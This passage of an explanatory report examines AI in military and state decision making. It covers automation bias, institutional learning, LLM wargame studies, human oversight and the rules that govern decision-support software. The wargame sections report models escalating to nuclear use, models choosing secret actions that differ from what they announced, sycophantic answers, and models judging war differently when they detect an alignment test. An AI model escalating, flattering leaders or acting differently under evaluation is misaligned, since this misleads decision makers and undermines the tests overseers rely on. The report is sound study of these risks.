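The claim that analysts would do worse with a model than without one is still conjecture. They can give it secret documents, as the analyst in the Chinese ship case apparently did, so it does not have to rely on its training data alone. Many human analysts also depend on English translations, and a model that reads Persian or Korean could let them use more sources. An article in the CIA's journal, *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they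 sound authoritative, but this too is a prediction. An agency could test whether a model makes analysts' forecasts worse by having some work with one and others without, then comparing their forecasts of events that happened after the model's training ended.

### The military as a complex system

Osonde Osoba, another of the project's researchers, treats military decision making as a complex adaptive system, in which people, units and machines keep adjusting to one another. A change in one office can therefore have unplanned effects elsewhere. For instance, if analysts in the invented ministry notice that the minister's software favours reports with a confident first line, they will start writing their reports that way.

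In his summary for Erskine's report, Osoba draws three lessons from this view. People and machines reason differently, which can improve decisions but also gives an enemy new ways to plant false information. Specialisation is useful, but it also means losing some skills. Technical explanations of an AI system's output will not settle who is accountable for it.

Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic, supports the point about accountability. The benefit of combining different kinds of reasoning is less certain, because Vaccaro and colleagues' review found mixed results. Osoba's general picture is hard to test because a system can adapt for better or worse. He also describes a hypothetical state whose careful rules for using AI slow its decisions so much that it is less able to deter an enemy. That delay would matter much more to a country facing a sudden attack than to one deciding whether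 to invade another.

### Can a state still learn from its wars?

After fighting a bad war, a government can examine what it did and change its rules and procedures, so that it acts differently even after the people involved have left. Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis call this institutional learning. Britain's Iraq Inquiry, which the government announced in 2009, was an attempt at this. The inquiry concluded in 2016 that Britain had joined the 2003 invasion before exhausting the peaceful alternatives. Officials then reviewed how advice and dissent reached ministers.

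In a summary in Erskine's report, Erskine and Davis argue that using AI throughout a state could weaken the state's ability to learn in four ways. It could disrupt chains of command, at least temporarily. It could hide steps in the reasoning from later investigators. Officials could build deference to machines into their procedures, for example by shortening the time allowed for checks. Systems that learn from old data could tie a state's plans to what it has done before. A state that learned less would also respond less to criticism from abroad, and might become more willing to break the norms against starting wars.

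The argument about procedures has the best support, since the Patriot crews' over-reliance was partly the US Army's own doing.

A ministry can save the question it asked a model, the documents it supplied and the answer, even though nobody can fully trace why the model wrote a particular sentence. This weakens the argument about hidden reasoning. The Iraq Inquiry, by contrast, had to piece together many conversations from papers and memories. Investigators might not get to see the saved records, however, as the Pentagon's handling of its Minab report suggests.

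Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general who contributed to the same project, expects AI to help armed forces adapt faster instead of staying stuck in the past. For instance, it could help them connect what small units learn in combat with decisions about strategy. But he thinks success will depend almost entirely on people, procedures and culture.

The last step, from poorer learning to more wars, is conjecture, and Erskine and Davis present it as a risk. States also learn badly without modern AI, as the US Army did after the Patriot shootdowns. To find out whether AI makes learning worse, researchers could compare how many of their inquiries' recommendations early-adopting and late-adopting departments had carried out five years later.

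### Language models as heads of state

The best-known experiments leave out the organisation and have AI models run simulated countries. Much of the discussion began with two studies from 2024, which used models that are now long out of date.

In the first, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had a language model play eight invented nations, each of which chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, over 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the results. All five models tested escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and their escalation followed no predictable pattern. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. One model played all eight nations in each game, so if it tended to be aggressive, every nation would have faced equally aggressive opponents. A policy brief on the study from Stanford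 University's AI institute, HAI, cites 2021 research which found that heavily computerised wargames were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

Rivera's study had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 107 national security experts and to teams simulated by AI models. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected their choices. They were also poor at imitating a group. When a model first had to write out the players' discussion, the players got on implausibly well, and telling the model that the players were pacifists or sociopaths made no significant difference.

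Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and a much more detailed game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders with nuclear weapons. Each pair met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

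Tactical nuclear weapons, which armies would use on or near a battlefield, appeared in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. A model chose it once, and the other two times a rule that simulated accidents replaced a model's action with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Nuclear threats and attacks were also poor deterrents, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of them.

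Deadlines seemed to make a large difference to how GPT-5.2 played. It lost all its games against other models when there was no deadline and won 75% of those with one. Its median peak on Payne's 1,000-point escalation scale was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of the change. Having a final turn is also unrealistic, because a leader who uses nuclear weapons on that turn never has to live with the result.

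The instructions may have encouraged aggression too. Some scenarios included a warning to a rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude repeated this when explaining why it had to press its advantage. In War on the Rocks, League and Dawson suggest that a game's goals cause escalation more than the model's own tendencies do. Their games gave the models no specified goals and let them write their own moves. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had attributed escalation to the training text, which contains much about nuclear coercion and little about backing down. League and Dawson ran each of their three cases only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

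### When the model only recommends

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, gave models a role closer to an adviser's by asking them to recommend a course of action. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, in versions with real countries as the decision maker. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Models recommended either threatening or using them between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model.

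These results look far less alarming than Payne's, but they count individual choices, while Payne's count whole games. Payne's games averaged about 31 separate choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 47% of games would include at least one (1 − 0.98³¹). So a model that almost always recommends restraint could still be dangerous in a long crisis if someone followed all its advice. That is still well short of Payne's 95%, so the set-up probably matters too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' study, whereas the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games in Payne's.

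The advice also depended on which country was asking. On average across the models, 31% of recommendations to North Korea were to threaten or use nuclear weapons, compared with 10% of those to the United States. This difference is not necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the share for three models by 4 to 8 percentage points.

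The inconsistency may be the most important finding for an organisation. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks once will probably never see that recommendation, but has a 20% chance of seeing nothing else. Either way, the paper for ministers will contain one clear answer and no sign that the model could have given a different one, which is another case of uncertainty absorption. Asking ten times and reporting the spread of answers would take almost no extra effort.

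Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and real advisers can ask for more information or suggest an option that is not on a list. A model might also answer differently when a question looks like a safety test, and *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports an effect of this kind.

### How much would leaders listen?

A model playing a president in a simulation decides alone, but when a model advises a real president, staff can drop its suggestion, ministers have their own views, and the president answers to voters and allies. In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (Axios, 2026), Payne said that nobody is handing chatbots control of missiles, but that chatbots already shape strategists' discussions.

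Games between models can help to estimate how often a model would recommend attacking, but not how often ministers would give way when they disagree with it. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In a hypothetical set of 100 similar crises, a government without AI would attack 10 times. It then gets a model that recommends attacking in 30 of them, regardless of what ministers already think. If ministers give way in one disagreement out of ten, the model's advice adds about 2.7 attacks and prevents 0.7, so the total rises from 10 to 12. If they give way half the time, it rises to 20.

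A model could also affect the decision without recommending war, for example by producing a false warning that a fleet is about to sail. Even advice that nobody follows might have some influence. Jensen and colleagues suggest that tools which readily propose nuclear threats could make such threats seem more normal, though they did not test this.

Research on officials answers only parts of the question. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in a crisis. According to his summary in Erskine's report, they generally trusted it, but their trust depended on factors such as human oversight and whether its purpose was lethal. The survey measured their attitudes and did not test how they act on AI advice. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a study of AI in crises between states, concluded that human decisions would remain central. It also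 found that knowing too little about an enemy's algorithms made escalation more likely, but only once the two sides were already fighting.

People can prefer AI advice without it changing their decisions. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), members of the public decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to a person's, but neither kind changed how much they chose to give. Ministers might be easier to influence, because they depend on others for facts such as what a foreign fleet is doing, while people deciding on a donation already know how generous they feel.

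Jensen and colleagues say that studies of people working with models are among the research still needed. A useful study would give three groups of officials the same simulated crisis and compare their decisions. One group would use a model that favours force, another would use a model that favours restraint, and the third would have no model.

### Seeing an enemy's fear

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, who study diplomacy and trust between states, think AI could make war less likely. Leaders in a crisis often see the other side's preparations as aggressive and their own as defensive. Holmes and Wheeler want leaders to have "security dilemma sensibility", which means considering that the other side may be acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have caused that fear. AI could help by finding patterns that analysts overlook. In the invented ministry, a model might detect that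 the fleet began taking on fuel two days after the ministry's own naval exercise, which the other side could have seen as preparation for an attack.

Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarises research that uses thought experiments about the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer. The researchers argue that AI should complement leaders' judgement, not replace it, because AI cannot feel fear or trust. They also warn that relying on AI too much could displace the personal contact through which leaders come to trust each other.

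Thought experiments about crises that ended peacefully cannot show that AI would have helped, but Payne's games provide some indirect evidence. In one, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a coming attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it identified a dangerous spiral but then escalated sharply, on the grounds that backing down would look weak. Models can produce the insight Holmes and Wheeler want without acting on it. This matters less when a model only advises, since the leader makes the decision, but a leader who has already declared the enemy hostile may get a sycophantic answer rather than that insight.

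It is also hard to know whether a model represents an enemy accurately. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), defence attachés from NATO countries played an Arctic wargame against an AI in the role of Russia. The attachés and outside specialists on Russia judged whether the AI's behaviour was plausible. This is a sensible first test, but if Western experts share a mistaken view of Russia, an AI that repeats the mistake will seem plausible to them.

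A reassuring explanation of an enemy's actions can be wrong. In October 1973, Israeli intelligence mistook Egypt's military build-up along the Suez Canal for an exercise, and Egypt attacked. An AI model that always looked for fear as the motive would make that error more often. A model would be more useful if it listed what each explanation predicts, such as whether hospital ships will leave port, so that analysts could check those predictions.

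AI could also restrain leaders by giving them more time. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI in early-warning systems could greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation if it gave leaders more time to decide. Benjamin Zala, another contributor to the Australian project, adds that AI could make a state more confident that its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike, which would reduce the pressure to use them early. Both effects depend on how leaders use the advantage, because a government that learns of an attack ten minutes sooner can spend the time checking the warning or preparing to fire.

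The Cuban missile crisis supports the case for giving leaders time to deliberate. On the first day, most of Kennedy's advisers leaned towards an air strike, but after several days of argument he chose a naval blockade. The crisis also shows the limits of better analysis. The Soviet Union had dozens of tactical nuclear warheads in Cuba for use against an invasion that American intelligence did not know about. An AI model using the CIA's files could not have found them. At best, it could have identified the invasion plan's assumption that there were none.

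## Which safeguards reduce these failures?

After the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy changed how his advisers worked, which is partly why they argued for days during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. Governments and armed forces that use AI can choose from many safeguards of this kind. Some have worked in experiments with students, but few have been properly tested in a ministry or headquarters. Human approval is the most popular safeguard but has some of the weakest results.

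### Human approval

Under human oversight, an official is meant to catch the machine's mistakes and allow for information it lacks. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and official manuals that rely on this. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but Green points out that a token signature is enough to get round such a restriction. Others require "meaningful" oversight, but none of them defines it.

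Green argues that people supervise algorithms badly. Police in London supervising a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. When American judges overrule the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, they often do so to detain people who would have been released based on their scores. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

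Green also thinks oversight rules can do harm, because they reassure people about tools that an agency should not be using. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court's worry about errors in the score still applies. If something goes wrong, the rule also makes it easier to blame the official who approved the output than the people who bought the tool.

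Most of this evidence concerns forecasts, which are unusually hard to check because the outcome is still unknown when, for example, a judge reads a defendant's risk score. Summaries are easier to check because an official can compare them with the original. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, one participant describes a social worker who asked Copilot to summarise an assessment. When she read the summary, she found that it described something completely different, and so avoided a care plan that might have been wrong. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that approvers are more likely to catch errors when they have the original and read it.

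Even with forecasts, some people are good at overruling the machine. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a study in which a subset of judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. It also reports that in a 2019 experiment by Green and a colleague, people who saw a risk score predicted better than people who did not, though still worse than the score alone. (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the score as no help to accuracy, which seems to be a mistake, since Green himself writes that such advice can improve predictions.)

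*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a larger experiment that tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. In the summer of 2023, the researchers asked 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job. About a third decided alone. The rest received advice from either a "fair" system that ignored sex and nationality or one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told them which system it came from. The professionals followed the two systems equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced bias against women but not bias based on nationality.

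The experiment paid overseers according to how well their chosen applicants performed and did not reward fairness. The discriminatory system was also somewhat more accurate on the researchers' data (about 92% against 85%), so overseers had a financial reason to follow it. Many real employers create similar incentives, though. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

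Green would move the main check to before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get approval from the public or its representatives. Such a rule might have forced the US Army to find out whether Patriot crews could catch the computer's errors. But nobody seems to have tested this proposal either, and it depends on agencies justifying their algorithms honestly. The Australian cabinet, for example, was wrongly told in the Robodebt proposal that the law did not need to change. Armed forces would also want to keep many of these documents secret.

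*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends random audits of how officials respond to AI advice. These would reveal an official who approves forty-page files in ten seconds each, but would be less likely to catch one who leaves each file open for ten minutes while doing something else.

### Training

Skitka's second flight simulator experiment, the one with single students and pairs, also compared three kinds of instruction. All the students knew that the automated aid could be wrong. Those told only that they *could* check its instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they *must* check followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Those also told how people come to rely too much on such aids followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group. Flashing the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect.

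Explaining the problem helped more than ordering people to be careful, but none of the training reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid failed to announce them. A trained person can double-check an instruction that appears on the screen, but to catch a missing alert they would have to watch the gauges the whole time. Training also leaves people with other tasks competing for their attention, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that people become complacent under those conditions.

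Green cites the same review as evidence that automation bias survives training. Skitka's result is compatible with that, because even her best-trained students followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Her students flew the simulator straight after their training, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have remembered six months later. Training is also only one possible reason the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice.

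Practice probably matters as much as instruction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training that includes cases in which the system is known to be wrong. Patriot crews instead went through years of drills that taught them to trust the computer. But good training can't make up for a bad display. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Airbus and Boeing cockpit designs and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, though it also recommends qualification standards for users.

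Many official plans offer only "AI literacy", meaning a general understanding of how AI works and where it fails. If CNN's account is right, this would have done little at Minab, where senior officers had already received alerts that the records were old but still needed a reason to wait. A reviewer who understands automation bias but has under three minutes for each target will still miss things, and may hesitate to reject a target if that means falling behind. Training cannot remove that pressure, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds the condition that overruling the system must not damage a person's career when managers are counting output.

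### Accountability

People may check more carefully if they expect to have to explain themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in another flight simulator experiment, published in 2000, by telling some students that they would have to justify particular aspects of their performance afterwards. Students who expected to justify the accuracy of their decisions, or their overall performance, made fewer automation errors than students who did not expect to justify anything. Expecting to justify response times or performance on the joystick task did not bring the same benefit.

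This is probably because people put their effort into what they expect to be questioned about. Looking at a gauge before obeying the aid takes a second or two, which helps a student who must defend every decision but hurts one who must defend a response time. If the same is true in a headquarters, telling reviewers that they are accountable for clearing the target list by noon could make them check less than if nobody had mentioned accountability.

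Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, found the result encouraging for military software. She worries that a screen can act as a "moral buffer", which lets users feel distant from the harm they do and treat the machine as in charge. She suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, so that nobody can leave the checking to others. This fits the finding that, in teams of AI agents, naming one safety lead worked better than making every agent responsible.

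Experienced professionals may respond less to accountability than students do. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make airline pilots accountable in a simulator, but the attempt had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more, but they may have been more conscientious people. Perhaps the instruction added little because pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, in which case it might add little for commanders either. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more positive result from 52 students who identified friends and enemies in a simulated battle. An aid that was right 60% of the time led to more errors than one right 80% of the time, but only among students who were not accountable.

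In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think harder mainly when they do not know what their audience wants to hear. When they do know, they tend to agree with the audience. If a minister has already announced that the fleet is about to sail, requiring an analyst to justify an assessment to that minister could make the assessment worse.

Some offices also require explanations only from people who disagree with the machine. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers in a public agency. According to the agency's public register, the caseworker has the final say. But a member of a civil society group pointed out that a caseworker who departs from the advice may have to write a justification, which quality-assurance staff then check. If writing each justification takes 20 minutes,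 a caseworker who overrules the tool in three of the day's 30 cases spends an hour more on paperwork than one who always agrees. The agency could remove much of this imbalance by also asking for written reasons in a random sample of the cases where staff agreed with the tool.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon which shows that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. This makes sense, because someone who finds one error in a thousand files gets very little for reading the other 999. It could therefore be a mistake for a government that buys a better system to cut its reviewers' pay or numbers because they now find fewer errors.

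### Challenge functions

A challenge function is a person, team or procedure that an organisation uses to dispute its own assumptions. One common form is a red team, which argues from an opponent's point of view or looks for ways to make a plan fail. People whose job is to dissent should risk less by doing so than Schlesinger did before the Bay of Pigs.

In a 1986 laboratory study by David Schweiger and colleagues, groups of business students who used a devil's advocate, or debated two opposing plans, made better recommendations than groups that aimed for consensus. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions. The experiments with AI devil's advocates had a similar pattern, although the benefits were less certain.

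Britain adopted the idea after the Iraq Inquiry. In 2018 the Ministry of Defence published *The Good Operation*, a handbook that encourages staff of any rank to offer "reasonable challenge" and recommends red teams, outside experts and wargames. In 2022 the ministry set up an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge to test its assumptions. These are sensible responses to what the inquiry found, but no one seems to have publicly evaluated whether they have changed any decisions. The handbook did not prevent a serious mistake in 2021, before the office existed. According to the foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, the central assessment was that Kabul was unlikely to fall that year. This doesn't prove that the handbook was useless, since American forecasts of how long Kabul would hold out were also wrong.

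Israel has a much older challenge function. After the surprise attack of 1973, its military intelligence service created a small unit whose Aramaic nickname roughly means "on the contrary". The unit writes papers arguing against the prevailing assessment, and its head can send them to senior officers and politicians. According to Israeli press reports, he warned several times in the weeks before October 2023 that Hamas might soon start a conflict. It is unclear how specific the warnings were. Most senior officers still believed Hamas was deterred when it attacked on 7 October and killed about 1,200 people.

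A unit that has to disagree with every prevailing assessment is easy to ignore. Suppose the assessment is wrong in one case out of 20. If the unit always objects, a general learns nothing from the fact that it objected, and the chance that the assessment is wrong is still 5%. If the unit may stay silent, and it objects to 80% of the wrong assessments and 10% of the sound ones, an objection raises the chance of a mistake to about 30%, which is a good reason to read it. But superiors can then reward the unit for staying silent. As a compromise, the unit could write against every important assessment and also state how strongly it believes its own case.

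Challengers can also be wrong. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, dispute its estimates of Soviet power. Team B found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that such a system might exist anyway. It also expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, roughly twice the actual number. Nearly all the members had been picked for their hard-line views, so the exercise mostly replaced one set of assumptions with another. Similarly, an AI model told to argue for the opposite conclusion will do so whether or not the evidence supports it, so somebody still has to judge the result.

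An office that challenges other offices also needs protection. The Pentagon had an Office of Net Assessment for half a century, partly to question other offices' assumptions. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its closure and asked for a plan to rebuild it in a different form.

### Learning from organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high reliability organisations. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could stop a landing by declaring the deck unsafe. When something went wrong, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. In one well-known story, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where an engine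 could have sucked it in. The commander sent the airborne aircraft to land ashore, and the next day held a ceremony to praise the sailor.

These habits address several failures at once. A sailor who can stop a landing does not have to assume that someone else has checked for danger, and one who is praised for admitting a mistake has less reason to hide it. But the researchers mainly studied organisations that were already doing well. Without a comparable group of organisations that had failed, it is hard to know which habits made the successful ones safe, or whether some accident-prone organisations had the same habits.

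The political scientist Scott Sagan put the theory to a harder test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. He found that organisations had often hidden or explained away their mistakes, and that safety devices could cause danger. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the connected alarm wrongly, so it signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan leaned towards the view of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are bound to happen in systems that have parts interacting in complicated ways and that leave little time to recover.

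The aircraft carrier is probably a better model for some uses of AI than for others. Its crew handles thousands of landings and learns within seconds whether each one worked. An office that reviews benefit claims could also get fairly quick feedback if it examined a sample of its decisions thoroughly. A cabinet decides on war too rarely to learn in this way.

#### Near misses and records of AI use

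Governments could copy the confidential system that NASA has run since 1976, through which pilots and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes. They usually escape penalties if they report an unintentional violation within ten days. The system has collected more than two million reports. An equivalent for AI would let the analyst in the Chinese ship case describe what the chatbot got wrong, so that other commands could look for the same problem. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, but there is no sign that anyone had warned the officers who prepared the boarding.

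Voluntary reports can't show how common an error is, because nobody knows how many people kept quiet. A headquarters that treated a low number of reports as a success would discourage reporting without reducing errors. People also tend to draw the wrong conclusion from near misses. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people judged a manager who had escaped disaster by luck almost as favourably as one whose project had simply succeeded. Such judgements make departures from a standard seem normal, so investigators need to treat a near miss as though the harm had occurred.

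Investigators need to know where AI was involved. The chief constable of West Midlands Police wrongly told MPs twice that AI had not produced a reference to a football match that never took place. A simple record of AI use would have corrected this in minutes. War on the Rocks notes that the review of the 2021 Kabul drone strike could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed, and argues that AI systems must keep records that make this possible. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) recommends that public bodies also record who justified an assessment of an AI system, who can scrutinise it and what would trigger action.

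The main difficulty is getting people to be honest about using AI. In 13 experiments reported in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people had less trust in those who admitted using it. An analyst who wants readers to believe a report therefore has a reason to leave the label off. Software could create the record automatically, at least on official systems, but an "AI-assisted" stamp would soon appear on nearly every document and mean very little. In the invented ministry, the minister would learn more from a note that a model had written the sentence about the fleet and that nobody had opened the photographs since.

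#### Staff who link developers and users

Some failures happen because developers and users misunderstand what the other is doing. Centcom staff expected Maven to find stale data, but Palantir did not think that was its job. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) call on armed forces to pay more attention to "integrators", the people who fit a system into an organisation and help developers and users understand each other. Integrators can be project managers, engineers, lawyers or specialists in how people use machines.

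The 2025 draft of *Integrators at War* describes what integrators should do at each stage of a system's life. They help decide what the system is for and whether AI suits the task, then make sure developers get relevant data. After testing, they fit the system into existing procedures and train the users. Once it is running, they maintain it and plan for switching it off. At Centcom, an integrator might have asked before the war which system would detect that a building had changed use. Palantir added such checks to Maven only after the strike.

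The supporting evidence is historical. Engineers took years to make aeroplanes work on ships, and poor use of codes helped American codebreakers uncover Japan's plan to attack Midway in 1942. These examples show that poor integration can make good technology fail, but not that appointing integrators would prevent it. Müller and colleagues also discuss the 2025 leak in which American officials planned strikes on Yemen in a Signal chat that accidentally included a journalist. They think well-trained integrators would have spotted the risks if anyone had involved them. But the officials already had secure government systems and chose not to use them, so they might not have consulted an integrator either. Without the authority to delay or stop a system, an integrator could do little to prevent a failure but could still be blamed for it.

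### Which rules reach decision-support systems?

Governments have written most of their rules on military AI with weapons in mind. The main American one is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has chosen. It requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials. The directive may cover software that is built into a weapon and points out targets to its operator. It does not clearly cover a system separate from the weapon, such as Maven, and it does not cover a chatbot that drafts an intelligence report. It is also the Pentagon's own policy, so a defence secretary can change it.

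The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is much broader, covering decision support as well as weapons. It recommends that states train the people who use or approve AI to make them less prone to automation bias. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding and has no inspectors. Müller and colleagues add that neither the declaration nor the *Blueprint for Action*, a similar text from an international summit in 2024, distinguishes between using AI to fight a war and using it to decide whether to start one.

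States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for over a decade. The current group of experts had a mandate to settle the elements of a possible agreement in time for a conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text. The drafts cover systems that engage targets without a person intervening, so they leave out software that recommends a target for an officer to approve. A separate UN discussion, to which Erskine's 2025 submission contributed, covers military AI more widely but has not produced binding rules.

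An older treaty, the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, might reach further. Article 36 requires its members to check whether any new weapon, "means or method of warfare" would break international law. Müller and colleagues argue in a 2025 draft that these reviews should cover AI that helps decide whether to go to war. That reading is open to dispute, and they concede that a review could hardly be conclusive because nobody can fully predict what such a system will do.

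The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed duties on human oversight. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and overrule them. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent people. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act for making the maker responsible for awareness of automation bias, when much of the bias comes from things that the organisation using the system controls, such as workload and incentives.

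For some systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions that include some police uses. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone, but each pair watched the same screen together. Separate checks could therefore make a real difference, if agencies take the requirement seriously.

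The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the reports in the invented ministry. It does cover AI that decides who gets public benefits or has to pay them back. But it is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably would not cover Robodebt's averaging. The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, 2 August 2028.

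Military decision-support software therefore falls mainly under voluntary declarations, internal policies and the general laws of war. The laws of war do not specifically require tests of how well people supervise such software. The table below compares the safeguards by the failures they address and the evidence for them.

| Safeguard | Failure addressed | Kind of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
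| Human approval | Errors by the machine | Many experiments and court records, mostly discouraging | Reviewers often cannot check the output, or overrule it wrongly |
| Public justification before adoption | Buying a system that nobody can supervise | Argument only | Depends on an honest account; hard to apply to secret systems |
| Training about over-reliance | Following wrong advice | One controlled experiment with students, with support from other research | Did not help people notice what the machine missed |
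| Accountability for accuracy | Automation bias, diffusion of responsibility | Positive results with students, none with airline pilots | Backfires if people answer for speed or only for disagreeing |
| Challenge functions | Groupthink, shared assumptions | Laboratory studies and a mixed historical record | Leaders can ignore, capture or close them |
| High reliability practices | Silence about errors, normalisation of deviance | Case studies, mainly of successful organisations | May not suit rare decisions with slow feedback |
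| Near-miss reporting | Repeating errors that did no harm the first time | Long use in aviation | Cannot measure how common errors are |
| Records of AI use | Uncertainty absorption, the problem of many hands | Cases where a record was missing | Admitting AI use lowers trust, so people may hide it |
| Integrators | Misunderstandings between developers and users | Historical examples | Little use without authority to stop a system |
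| Laws and declarations | Uneven or missing safeguards | Legal texts, with little record of enforcement | Mostly voluntary, postponed or limited to weapons |
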